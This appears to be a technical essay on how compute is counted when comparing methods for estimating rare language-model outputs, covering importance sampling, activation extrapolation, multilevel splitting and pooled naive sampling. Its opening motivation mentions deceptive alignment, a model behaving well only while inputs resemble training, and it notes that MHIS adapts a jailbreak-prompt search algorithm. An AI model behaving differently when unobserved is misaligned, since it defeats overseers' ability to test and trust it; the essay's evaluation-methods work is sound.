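# Counting compute when methods for estimating rare language model outputs are compared at equal budget

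## The estimation problem and the methods compared

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine learning model produces a rare kind of output. Given a model, a source of inputs and a property of the output that a program can check, an evaluator wants to know what fraction of inputs lead to an output with that property, even when the fraction is so small that ordinary testing would not find a single case. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turns the task into a benchmark for language models and compares four methods on it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reuses that benchmark and adds a fifth method.

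Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to prevent catastrophic behaviour by AI systems. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's summary of the paper, gives its reasons for studying the problem. A deployed model may handle far more inputs than it met in training, so a very rare failure can still happen. Inputs can also shift towards the cases where the model fails, whether or not an attacker causes the shift. And a model might behave well only while its inputs look like training inputs, which ARC calls deceptive alignment. An estimate of the failure rate could also be used in training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC describes a plan to train a model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

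### One token, one model, one distribution

The benchmark is much more modest than that plan. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The models here are small transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. The layers turn the input into lists of numbers called activations. The last activation, a list of 512 numbers, matters most for what follows. The model rescales this list (a step called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a table of learned weights with 512 rows and one column per vocabulary token, to produce one output score, or logit, for each token.

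A backward pass follows a forward pass and computes the gradient, the list of rates at which an output score would change with the inputs or the weights. Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so the methods below write an input as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for every position and a column for every vocabulary token. The gradient then gives, for every position and every possible replacement token, a linear approximation of how far that replacement would move the target's logit. A single backward pass produces all of these approximations, so two of the methods use one despite the extra compute.

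In the benchmark the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output and chance enters only through the draw of inputs. For a model M, an input distribution D and a target token t, the quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with p between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, and the phrase "He screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, every position is independent of the others. ARC concedes that this is restrictive, but one of the methods cannot be defined without it.

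### Why counting fails

Naive Monte Carlo is the obvious approach: draw N inputs from D, run the model on each, count the hits (inputs on which t comes out on top) and divide by N. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution with mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error, and for small p it simplifies:

relative standard error ≈ 1/√(Np).

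The error therefore depends only on the expected number of hits. With N = 65,536 (2¹⁶), which is roughly the budget in the published comparisons, and p = 10⁻⁶, the expected number of hits is 0.066 and the relative standard error is about 390%. Even this understates the problem, because no possible estimate is close to p. About 94% of runs record no hits and return zero. Nearly all the others record exactly one hit and return 1/65,536, which is fifteen times too high.

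The table applies the formula across the benchmark's range. Its last two columns use 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. Wu and Hilton ran that many to obtain their reference probabilities, which are close to the true values, and scored every method against them.

| True probability p | Expected hits, 2¹⁶ inputs | Chance of no hit at all | Expected hits, 2³² inputs | Relative standard error, 2³² inputs |
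|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 52% | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 94% | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00066 | 99.93% | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 99.993% | 4.3 | 48% |

Even the reference probabilities are rough at the bottom of the range, as Parulekar and Liu point out using the same formula. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 expected hits, or 100 million inputs at p = 10⁻⁶ and 100 billion at p = 10⁻⁹. The same arithmetic applies to whole generated texts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) starts from the observation that an event of probability μ occurs about once in 1/μ ordinary samples.

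### Importance sampling: ITGIS and MHIS

One way out is to draw inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the target token comes out more often, and then correct for having done so. Write D(x) and Q(x) for the probability of input x under each distribution. The importance sampling identity is

Pr[M(x) = t] = E[ (D(x)/Q(x)) · 1(M(x) = t) ], with x drawn from Q on the right-hand side,

where 1(M(x) = t) equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Each hit counts for less than one, in proportion to how far Q inflated its chances. Suppose that Q makes the target a thousand times more frequent, so that a target with p = 10⁻⁶ now comes out once in a thousand draws. Then 65,536 draws give about 66 hits, each with a weight near 1/1,000, and the relative standard error falls from 390% to about 12%. That is the good case, with equal weights. If the weights vary widely, a few hits dominate the average.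 If Q hardly ever produces some family of inputs that trigger the target, the estimate will usually come out too low, and the sample gives no warning of it.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds Q one position at a time. Each token at each position gets a score, which is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to that token, and Q favours tokens with high scores:

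Qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ Dᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Here i is the position, sᵢ the score and T a temperature, a setting that controls how hard Q leans towards high scores. Among all distributions this exponential form is the one that maximises the expected score minus T times a standard measure of distance from D. The definition is circular, since the scores are averages over inputs drawn from Q itself, so a program has to approach it in rounds:

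1. Draw inputs from the current Q and run the model on them. (Forward passes.)
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit for those inputs. (Backward passes.)
3. Average the gradients into scores and rebuild Q from them. (Other arithmetic.)
4. Repeat, and average the weights D(x)/Q(x) over the draws, with zero for every miss. (Other arithmetic, since the forward pass has already settled whether t came out on top.)

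ITGIS treats positions as independent, so it fails when the target depends on a combination of tokens. In ARC's example, the target's logit is high only if the last two input tokens are identical, a condition that adjusting each position independently cannot capture.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead, by the target's logit zₜ(x):

Q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(zₜ(x)/T).

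MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, because it does not split into separate positions, so it uses a random walk over inputs. Each step picks a position at random, computes the gradient of the target's logit there (a forward pass and a backward pass), and draws a replacement token with probabilities weighted by that gradient. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts or rejects the change based on the two inputs' probabilities under Q and the chances of proposing the change and its reverse. This requires the logit and gradient at the new input as well, plus some trivial arithmetic.

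In the long run, the walk samples inputs from Q. Its early steps depend on where it started, so they are no use for the estimate, but they take as much compute as later steps. Each later input x has weight D(x)/Q(x), which equals exp(−zₜ(x)/T) times an unknown constant. Because the weights must average 1 under Q, the walk's samples can be used to estimate this constant with only arithmetic.

Both methods have to find inputs on which the model outputs the target. When they find none, they return zero, as naive Monte Carlo does, and Parulekar and Liu report that this happens often for the rarest tokens.

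### Activation extrapolation: GLD and QLD

For some models, no feasible search would find a triggering input. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can work backwards from a hash to an input, yet the probability of a given hash is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random. ARC had argued in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* for methods of this sort, which do not evaluate the model on concrete bad inputs. Activation extrapolation is its first attempt at such a method for language models. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the resulting activations or logits, and computes how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the target.

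Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest version, and Wu and Hilton meant it as a baseline. It runs one forward pass per sampled input and records the target's logit minus the highest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these differences, using their mean and standard deviation, and computes the probability that a draw from it is at least zero. (In practice Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula, which closely approximates this probability in the tail.) After the forward passes, the method needs only a few sums per target token. The fit looks crude because a normal distribution always puts some probability above zero. The actual difference can never exceed zero, since the highest logit is taken over all tokens, including the target.

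Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) gets more out of the same forward passes by recombining them.

1. Run the model on n inputs from D and keep the final activation of each. (Forward passes.)
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that their coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, an operation called whitening. (Other arithmetic.)
3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that makes the model output t, and take its direction. (Other arithmetic, using the unembedding matrix but none of the model's earlier layers.)
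4. Split every whitened activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b. (Other arithmetic.)
5. Combine every a with every b, and count the combinations for which t has the highest logit. (Other arithmetic.)

The estimate is the share of winning combinations:

p ≈ (1/n²) · (number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ makes t the top token).

With n = 65,536 there are 2³² pairs, the same as the number of inputs used to compute the reference probabilities, and the smallest non-zero estimate drops from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The pairs are not independent observations, since each part appears in 65,536 of them. QLD can count the pairs that produce t without testing each one. For a fixed b, every logit changes linearly with a, so the values of a that give t the largest logit form a single interval. A program sorts the a values once and looks up how many fall inside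 the interval for each b. ARC says the work then grows only slightly faster than n.

QLD assumes that a and b are independent when it recombines the parts, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD overestimates, most markedly for the rarest tokens, and they attribute this to dependence that remains after whitening. The choice of direction also matters because QLD works best when a and b contribute about equally to producing the target token. For this reason, Wu and Hilton chose the shortest vector after trying several candidates.

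### Climbing towards the rare region: GA-AMLS

Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), the method that Parulekar and Liu added, also works on activations but breaks the rare event into a sequence of common ones. It measures progress by the margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. Once the margin reaches zero, the target has the top logit. The probability of reaching zero is the probability of passing a first, low threshold, times the probability of passing a second threshold given the first, and so on up to zero.

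1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D and keep the activations. (Forward passes.)
2. Whiten them, and adopt as a stand-in for their distribution a Student-t distribution in each coordinate, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. (Other arithmetic.)
3. Start a population of 2,000 activations, drawn from those collected, and compute the margin of each. (LayerNorm and a multiplication by the unembedding matrix, which together make up the last stage of a forward pass.)
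4. Set a threshold that 40% of the population passes. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction that passed, discard the rest, and copy survivors until the population is back to 2,000. (Other arithmetic.)
5. Move each copy 900 times, by small random steps with a drift towards typical activations. Reject any step that falls below the threshold, and put the others to a Metropolis–Hastings test. (A gradient and a new margin for every step.)
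6. Return to step 4 until the threshold reaches zero. The product of the fractions is the estimate.

If 40% survive each round, the product falls to about 10⁻⁶ after fifteen rounds. That comes to about 27 million proposed steps for one target token, and each step needs its own margin.

The "gradient" in the method's name is the gradient of the fitted Student-t distribution, not of the model. With Parulekar and Liu's settings, it equals −6u/(5 + u²) for a coordinate with value u, so computing it takes a few operations and no backward pass.

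GA-AMLS relies on modelling assumptions too. It estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution, which also treats the coordinates as independent. The activations its population reaches, like QLD's recombined activations, may not correspond to any actual sequence of tokens. Parulekar and Liu state both limits, and they attribute the method's worst underestimates, most of them on the hexadecimal strings, to the fit rather than the random steps.

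### Why anyone insists on an equal budget

How good a method is depends on the compute budget. With unlimited compute, naive Monte Carlo can estimate any of these probabilities to any accuracy, so the other methods would have no purpose. The benchmark relies on this for its reference probabilities, which come from naive Monte Carlo with 65,536 times as many inputs as the tested methods could use. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS would do worse than naive Monte Carlo in that limit, because more samples do not remove the error caused by a distribution with the wrong shape.

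ARC has since reoriented its research around beating random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, according to *Competing with sampling* (2025). *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the conjecture behind this goal, the matching sampling principle. It holds that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure should be able to match or beat random sampling at estimating anything sampling can estimate. Testing either the goal or the conjecture requires specifying how much compute each method may use.

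For naive Monte Carlo this is easy, because practically all its work is forward passes. The other methods mix in work of other kinds, and four of them can be counted in more than one way:

- Forward passes. GA-AMLS scores its population with only the last stage of the model, millions of times over. An evaluator can count each scoring as a pass, as a fraction of one or as nothing. The passes that collect activations for QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS serve every target token, so it also matters whether each token pays for all of them or for a share.
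- Backward passes. ITGIS and MHIS need them, and a budget that counts only inputs lets them in free.
- Fitting. Whitening, the search for QLD's shortest vector and GA-AMLS's random steps run none of the model's layers before the last stage. In a tally of passes they can vanish, however long they take.
- Setup. Someone has to choose the temperatures for ITGIS and MHIS, and the step counts and tail shape for GA-AMLS, before the counted run begins. Other methods need far more preparation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that methods which sample from a biased distribution typically have to learn that distribution first.

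Two units make it possible to compare these different kinds of work. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Forward-pass equivalents measure work as the number of forward passes that would require the same amount of arithmetic.

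## What the original comparison counted in its budget

Wu and Hilton gave each method a budget of 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls, rather than a budget in FLOPs or forward-pass equivalents. A model call is one input that the model processes, and it counts as one call whether or not a backward pass follows. Their results therefore rank the methods at roughly equal numbers of inputs. The ranking at equal compute could differ, depending on how much other work each method does per input.

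The experiment pairs three transformers, all trained on a mixture of web text and program code, with eight input distributions, for 24 combinations. For each combination, Wu and Hilton randomly picked 256 target tokens whose probabilities fell within the benchmark's range. The hexadecimal strings had too few such tokens for the larger models, so that distribution has only 159 targets for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer model. To guard against overfitting, Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and settled every detail before running the other four.

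Computing the reference probabilities took about 103 billion forward passes, at 2³² inputs per combination, and no method's budget includes any of them. Leaving them out is reasonable if the reference probabilities are used only to score the estimates. But Wu and Hilton also used them to fit a curve to each method's estimates before scoring, and an evaluator in practice would not have them.

### Why 65,536 inputs

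Wu and Hilton wanted a budget at which naive Monte Carlo would almost never record a hit but QLD could still detect the rarest targets. The first condition puts the budget below 100,000, because a token with p = 10⁻⁵ appears about once in 100,000 inputs. The second puts it at 31,623 or above. QLD recombines n activations into n² pairs, and n² must be at least a billion for the expected number of winning pairs to reach one when p = 10⁻⁹. The only powers of two between these limits are 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶.

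| Inputs | Expected hits for naive Monte Carlo at p = 10⁻⁵ | Expected winning pairs for QLD at p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁴ = 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 0.66 | 4.3 |
| 2¹⁷ = 131,072 | 1.3 | 17 |
| 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 10 | 1,100 |

The last column assumes that QLD's two parts are independent. Where they are not, the number of winning pairs can be much too high or much too low, however large it is.

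So the budget fits the range of target probabilities, given QLD's quadratic gain. This is a sensible way to test whether the gain is real, but it means that the published ranking applies only to a narrow range of budgets. With a million inputs, naive Monte Carlo would start to give usable estimates for the most common targets, with a relative standard error of about 31% at p = 10⁻⁵. QLD would gain much less from the extra inputs than one would expect from the table, since Wu and Hilton found that its performance levels off as the number of samples grows. The error that remains after that presumably comes from the assumption of independence.

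An evaluator who decides that ITGIS and MHIS got more compute than QLD can correct the comparison in two ways. Giving QLD more inputs may hardly improve it, because of the plateau. Cutting ITGIS and MHIS back to QLD's level could change the losses a good deal more. Both corrections make compute equal, so the evaluator needs some other reason to choose between them.

### The ledger

Wu and Hilton list the budgets in an appendix, and the table below groups them by method. The second column gives the number of inputs the model processes for each target token.

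| Method | Inputs for one target | Work outside the count | What all targets share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 2⁸ batches of 2⁸ = 65,536 | A backward pass for each input (mentioned, not counted); rebuilding the sampling distribution | Nothing |
| MHIS | (2¹⁰ + 2¹¹) batches of 2⁵ = 98,304 | A backward pass for each input (not mentioned in the budget); proposal and acceptance arithmetic | Nothing |
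| QLD | 65,536 | Whitening; finding the shortest vector; splitting, sorting and counting | The forward passes and the whitening |
| GLD | 65,536 | A mean and a standard deviation for each target | The forward passes |
| Naive Monte Carlo | None (a constant takes its place) | Fitting the constant | Would share all its forward passes |

ITGIS uses exactly the nominal budget. It draws 256 batches of 256 inputs, which leaves none for a separate warm-up. The early batches seldom produce the target because the sampling distribution has barely shifted towards it, but they still count towards the budget.

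For MHIS, the nominal budget of 65,536 inputs covers only the 2,048 batches used in the estimate. It excludes the 1,024 batches (32,768 inputs) of burn-in, the early part of the random walk that is discarded, so the model actually processes 98,304 inputs, 50% more than the nominal budget. ITGIS also needs early inputs to adapt its sampling distribution, but those inputs count toward its budget.

An evaluator could give the two samplers equal budgets by limiting MHIS to 65,536 inputs in total, including burn-in. If the burn-in kept its length, 32,768 inputs would remain for the estimate, half of what MHIS used. Halving the sample raises the standard error of an ordinary average by about 41%, but the effect on MHIS could be smaller or larger. Consecutive inputs in a walk differ in at most one position, so they carry less information than the same number of fresh draws, and the error may depend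 mainly on whether the walk reaches the right region at all. A shorter burn-in would leave more inputs for the estimate, but some of them might still reflect the starting point.

Wu and Hilton also leave the compute for backward passes out of the budget. They mention these passes for ITGIS but not for MHIS, though both methods need them, so a reader who saw only the budget would think MHIS uses only forward passes. Counting any compute for backward passes puts both samplers over the nominal budget, and MHIS already exceeds it without them.

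QLD and GLD have no backward passes and no burn-in. One set of forward passes serves all 256 tokens, but the original comparison counts the full set for each token. This overstates the compute both methods need when someone wants many estimates from the same model and distribution. The comparison also understates QLD's compute by leaving out everything it does after the forward passes. QLD has to repeat its search for the shortest vector for every token, and each search must satisfy one condition for each of the 48,261 other tokens in the vocabulary, since the target's score has to exceed all of theirs.

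Most of these omissions favour the importance samplers when only one estimate is needed, and sharing work across estimates increases that advantage when hundreds are needed. The exception is the omission of QLD's work after the forward passes, which could offset the advantage if the search takes a lot of compute.

### The constant in place of naive Monte Carlo

The ledger's row for naive Monte Carlo lists no inputs because Wu and Hilton never ran it as a competitor. Instead, they used a constant, the single number that best fits the reference probabilities of all the target tokens in a given combination. They reasoned that every target has a probability below 1/65,536, so naive Monte Carlo would return zero nearly every time. If it returned zero for every token, an evaluator couldn't tell which tokens are rarer, and the fitted adjustment would turn all its estimates into the same number.

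The substitution is nearly exact for most of the range but fairly rough at the top, where a target with p = 10⁻⁵ has a 48% chance of at least one hit in 65,536 inputs. A hit is informative because the token is then probably one of the more common targets.

To estimate how much this could matter, suppose the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Naive Monte Carlo would record at least one hit for about 6% of them, or 16 of 256 tokens. On the loss Wu and Hilton used (lower is better), the best constant estimate would score 2.39. Using one value for the tokens with a hit and a lower value for the rest would score 2.24, an improvement of about 0.14.

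The constant's actual average for the four-layer model was 2.62, which suggests that the real targets are skewed towards the rare end. Skewing the assumed spread until the constant scores about 2.62 leaves roughly a dozen tokens with hits and an improvement of about 0.16 over the constant, which would put naive Monte Carlo near 2.46. The improvement in a real run could well be smaller because there are so few hits to fit.

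GLD averaged 2.48 on that model. Its lead over "naive sampling" is about the size of the error in the substitution, so the published figures give little reason to believe that GLD beats naive Monte Carlo at four layers. QLD averaged 2.16 and should keep a comfortable lead. Wu (2025) writes that activation extrapolation "strongly beats the baseline of naive sampling", which looks right for QLD but too strong for GLD. The claim comes from the thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, whose chapter on the subject largely repackages the paper.

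### The losses

The loss is the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the reference probability and q is the estimate. It is zero for a perfect estimate, depends only on the ratio p/q, and penalises underestimating p by a given factor more than overestimating it by the same factor.

The table gives averages over all eight distributions for the four-layer model. For scale, the last two columns show how far off a method would have to be on every token, always in the same direction, to get the same loss.

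| Method | Average loss, 4 layers | Lead over the constant | Equivalent overestimate | Equivalent underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 1.14 | 11 times | 3.8 times |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 0.70 | 18 times | 4.4 times |
| QLD | 2.16 | 0.46 | 23 times | 4.7 times |
| GLD | 2.48 | 0.14 | 31 times | 5.1 times |
| Constant | 2.62 | – | 36 times | 5.3 times |

Even the best method is far from accurate, but the order is clear at four layers, where MHIS leads ITGIS by 0.44. At two layers they nearly tie, with MHIS at 1.653 and ITGIS at 1.696. MHIS ran 50% more inputs than ITGIS there, so its 2.5% lower loss doesn't establish that it would win at equal compute. It might still win with a smaller budget, but the averages can't settle this because they give each method's loss at only one budget, not how fast that loss rises as the budget shrinks.

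ITGIS leads QLD by 0.24 at four layers, but results vary considerably across the 24 combinations of model and distribution. QLD beats at least one of the two importance samplers in 10 combinations and both in only one, the one-layer model on the distribution of Spanish tokens. In the other 23, an evaluator who knew in advance which importance sampler to use would have done better with it than with QLD.

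Nobody knows that in advance, so the 10 combinations matter too. In nine of them QLD finishes between the two samplers, so the familiar summary that importance sampling beats activation extrapolation holds for only one sampler. These are the combinations in which a change to the budget could most easily change the practical advice. That could happen if the better sampler came to require too much compute, even if QLD still did not overtake it.

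### What the published code adds

Wu and Hilton released their code, and the later corrections concern QLD. They acknowledge in a footnote that their QLD code contained bugs. Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark and fixed an error they found in the search for the shortest vector.

At the shortest vector, the target only ties with at least one rival, so some of the conditions hold with no margin. A program needs a small tolerance here, or rounding errors will make it reject good answers. The public code applied the tolerance in the wrong direction. It treated conditions that held by a narrow margin as violated, instead of accepting conditions that failed by a narrow margin. The mistake therefore affected the kind of vector that the search was supposed to find.

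Parulekar and Liu report that the fix improves on QLD's published results. The published losses therefore understate QLD's performance, and ITGIS's lead of 0.24 at four layers is probably too large. The fix doesn't change QLD's compute, since QLD runs the model on the same 65,536 inputs either way. An evaluator should still make the fix before recounting the budget, because otherwise the losses would include a programming error and any change in the ranking would be hard to attribute.

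Neither correction concerns burn-in or backward passes, so those entries in the ledger are based only on the paper's description. One of them could differ considerably depending on how the code works. Each step of the random walk needs the target's logit and gradient at both the current input and the proposed one. A program that stores the results for the current input processes one new input per step, which matches the ledger's 98,304 inputs if each batch moves 32 walks forward by one step. A program that recomputes the results for both inputs at every step would produce exactly the same estimates but process about 196,608 inputs, three times the nominal budget.

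## Dividing shared costs among many target tokens

The two published comparisons differ in how they count the forward passes that QLD shares among its targets. Wu and Hilton count all of the shared passes toward every target, which is correct for someone who wants a single estimate. Parulekar and Liu leave them out of the compute per target, which is strictly correct only for an unlimited number of targets. Neither paper calculates the compute per target for the benchmark's usual 256 targets.

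### The break-even formula

Suppose a method does some work once, at a shared cost S, and further work for every target, at a cost c. For K targets,

total cost = S + K·c, and cost per target = S/K + c.

A rival method that starts afresh for every target costs K·c_other in total. The two totals are equal when

K = S / (c_other − c).

Above this break-even number, the method with the shared cost uses less compute. If c is at least c_other, that method never breaks even. If the other method also has a shared cost, the difference between the two shared costs replaces S.

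The same formula applies whenever people do work once and use the result many times, a strategy that *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) calls amortization. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) derives it for an AI agent that draws on recorded demonstrations by a more expensive model. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) repeats a recommendation that researchers publish the break-even number, and notes that this number has a minimum. However fast it runs, a neural network trained on 1,000 solved equations cannot break even until it has solved about 1,000 more, because someone had to solve the first 1,000 in the ordinary way.

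QLD's break-even point against ITGIS has a similar lower bound. QLD runs 65,536 forward passes that are shared across all targets, while ITGIS runs 65,536 for each target. If backward passes aren't counted, the break-even point is therefore at least one target, even if QLD's other work required no compute.

### One target and 256 targets

Parulekar and Liu report costs per target for the two-layer model, in FLOPs and in seconds. Their ITGIS figure of 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs includes only forward passes. It can also be used as QLD's shared cost, since both methods run the same number of inputs. A backward pass is usually counted as two forward passes, so including backward passes triples the ITGIS figure to 6.9 × 10¹³. The rest of the table is calculated from these published figures.

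| Method | Shared cost | Added by each target | Per target, K = 1 | Per target, K = 10 | Per target, K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLD | 2.3 × 10¹³ | Negligible | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹² | 9.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| QLD | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹² | 3.4 × 10¹² |
| ITGIS, forward passes only | None | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| ITGIS with backward passes | None | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
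| MHIS, as published | None | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
| GA-AMLS | 2.3 × 10¹³ | About 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |

For a single target, QLD uses about 15% more compute than ITGIS if only forward passes count, and about 60% less if backward passes count too. The fuller count is closer to the real work. The break-even point is 1.2 targets under the first convention and 0.35 under the second, so QLD uses less compute under either one when there are two or more targets for the same model and distribution.

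For 256 targets, QLD uses 3.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per target, which is 7 times less than ITGIS without backward passes and 20 times less with them. Counting model calls would make the gap look far larger. QLD's 65,536 calls come to 256 per target, while ITGIS makes 256 times as many (65,536) and MHIS 384 times as many (98,304). This count is misleading because it omits QLD's fitting, which involves no model calls but makes up 97% of its FLOPs per target once 256 targets share the rest. GLD does almost no work per target, so forward-only ITGIS does use 256 times as much compute per target. The ratio could be larger, since Wu and Hilton say that estimating GLD's mean and standard deviation takes far fewer than 65,536 samples.

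Sharing passes among ten targets gives QLD most of the possible saving. ITGIS then uses 4 to 12 times as much compute as QLD, and with an unlimited number of targets it would use 7 to 21 times as much. Going from 256 targets to an unlimited number hardly changes QLD's compute per target, so Parulekar and Liu understate it by less than 3% on the benchmark when they leave out the shared passes. For a single target, the same omission understates it by a factor of eight.

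The gap is wider in running time. The median times per target are 1.33 seconds for QLD, 72 for ITGIS, 132 for MHIS and 408 for GA-AMLS. At those rates, 256 targets would take QLD about six minutes, ITGIS five hours, MHIS nine hours and GA-AMLS 29 hours. QLD's time excludes the shared forward passes, but these should add little more than a minute, since ITGIS takes 72 seconds to do the same number of forward passes plus the backward passes.

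Sharing saves GA-AMLS almost no compute, because the activations it reuses account for less than 1% of the compute for a single estimate. Each target also takes far more compute than a complete ITGIS run, so GA-AMLS uses more than ITGIS however many targets there are. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that this may rule out very large sweeps over target tokens. The two-layer model alone has 1,951 targets across the eight distributions, which would take GA-AMLS about nine days and QLD about 45 minutes.

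How much work the targets can share depends partly on how the program is written. Multiplying 65,536 activations by the unembedding matrix takes about 3.2 × 10¹² FLOPs, which is probably nearly all of QLD's compute per target. But the forward passes have already computed every logit of every original activation, and changing the part of an activation that lies along QLD's chosen direction shifts its logits by a multiple of one fixed list of numbers. A program that stored the original logits, about 13 gigabytes at four bytes each, could therefore work out QLD's intervals for each new target with a few operations per logit, or roughly 10¹⁰ FLOPs. The search for the shortest vector would add to this, but Wu and Hilton describe it as a trivial part of the total. The estimates would be the same apart from rounding. QLD's advantage over ITGIS at 256 targets might then grow from between 7 and 20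 times to a hundred times or more. This follows from the algebra, but neither paper reports trying it.

### One naive run counts every token

Naive Monte Carlo shares its samples among target tokens even more completely than QLD does. Each input has one top token, so a single forward pass is a trial for all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary. Wu and Hilton use this to get every token's reference probability from one run per model and distribution.

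The constant that replaces naive sampling in their comparison nevertheless assumes a separate budget for each target. An evaluator who has the compute for 256 separate ITGIS runs could instead spend all of it on one naive run. If each target's budget is worth m forward passes, the pooled run has K·m inputs, and its relative standard error for a token of probability p is

1/√(K·m·p).

Pooling the budgets of 256 targets therefore cuts the error by a factor of 16.

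The table gives the expected number of hits per token when a naive run gets all the compute that each method uses for 256 targets. ITGIS appears under both conventions. When backward passes are counted, its pool is 3 × 2²⁴ inputs, or about 50 million.

| True probability p | QLD's cost (2.5 × 10⁶ inputs) | ITGIS, forward only (1.7 × 10⁷) | ITGIS with backward passes (5.0 × 10⁷) | GA-AMLS's cost (about 2 × 10⁹) |
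|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 25 | 168 | 503 | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 17 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 | 1.7 | 5 | 200 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0025 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 2 |

With the full compute used by ITGIS, naive sampling would have a relative standard error of about 4% at p = 10⁻⁵, 14% at 10⁻⁶ and 45% at 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁸, it would never sample the token in about 60% of runs. These are expected values from the binomial formula. Neither paper includes a pooled comparison.

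How much of the benchmark this covers depends on how rare the targets are. Parulekar and Liu sort the targets into five bands by how often each came up in the 2³² reference inputs. For the two-layer model, 516 of the 1,951 targets came up at least 2,000 times. A pooled run of 50 million inputs would be expected to hit each of those at least 23 times, for an error of at most 21%. The expected number of hits is between 2 and 23 for each of another 465 targets, and below 2.4 for each of the remaining 970, about half of the total. Many of those 970 would get no hits.

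The bands also allow a rough estimate of the average Itakura–Saito loss, if we assume that targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band and that every hit count is assigned its best single estimate, which is close to what Wu and Hilton's fitted curve would do. The loss is about 0.3 when the budget is all of ITGIS's compute, and about 0.45 when it is only the compute for ITGIS's forward passes. The published averages for this model are 1.70 for ITGIS and 1.65 for MHIS. As a check, the same assumptions give 2.62 for the best constant, and Wu and Hilton report 2.59.

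The margin is so wide that errors in the assumptions are unlikely to reverse the result. By this calculation, importance sampling beats naive sampling on the benchmark only if naive sampling has to be rerun for every target.

The comparison with QLD is closer, and the ranking at 256 targets may depend on how a matrix multiplication is programmed. A naive sampling run with QLD's total compute, 2.5 million inputs, would have a loss of about 1.0 by the same method, against a published 2.09 for QLD. Correcting the programming error in QLD would lower its loss, but the loss would have to halve to match naive sampling. If stored logits instead made QLD's work per target small, the equal budget would shrink towards the 65,536 shared inputs. Naive sampling would then go back to recording almost nothing, and QLD would have a clearly lower loss.

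GA-AMLS fares worst. Running it for 256 targets takes as much compute as about 2 billion forward passes, nearly half the number used to estimate the reference probabilities. Naive sampling with that many passes would produce an average of about 20 hits for a target with probability 10⁻⁸, giving a standard error of about 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the estimate. At 10⁻⁹, it would average two hits, and about one run in seven would record none.

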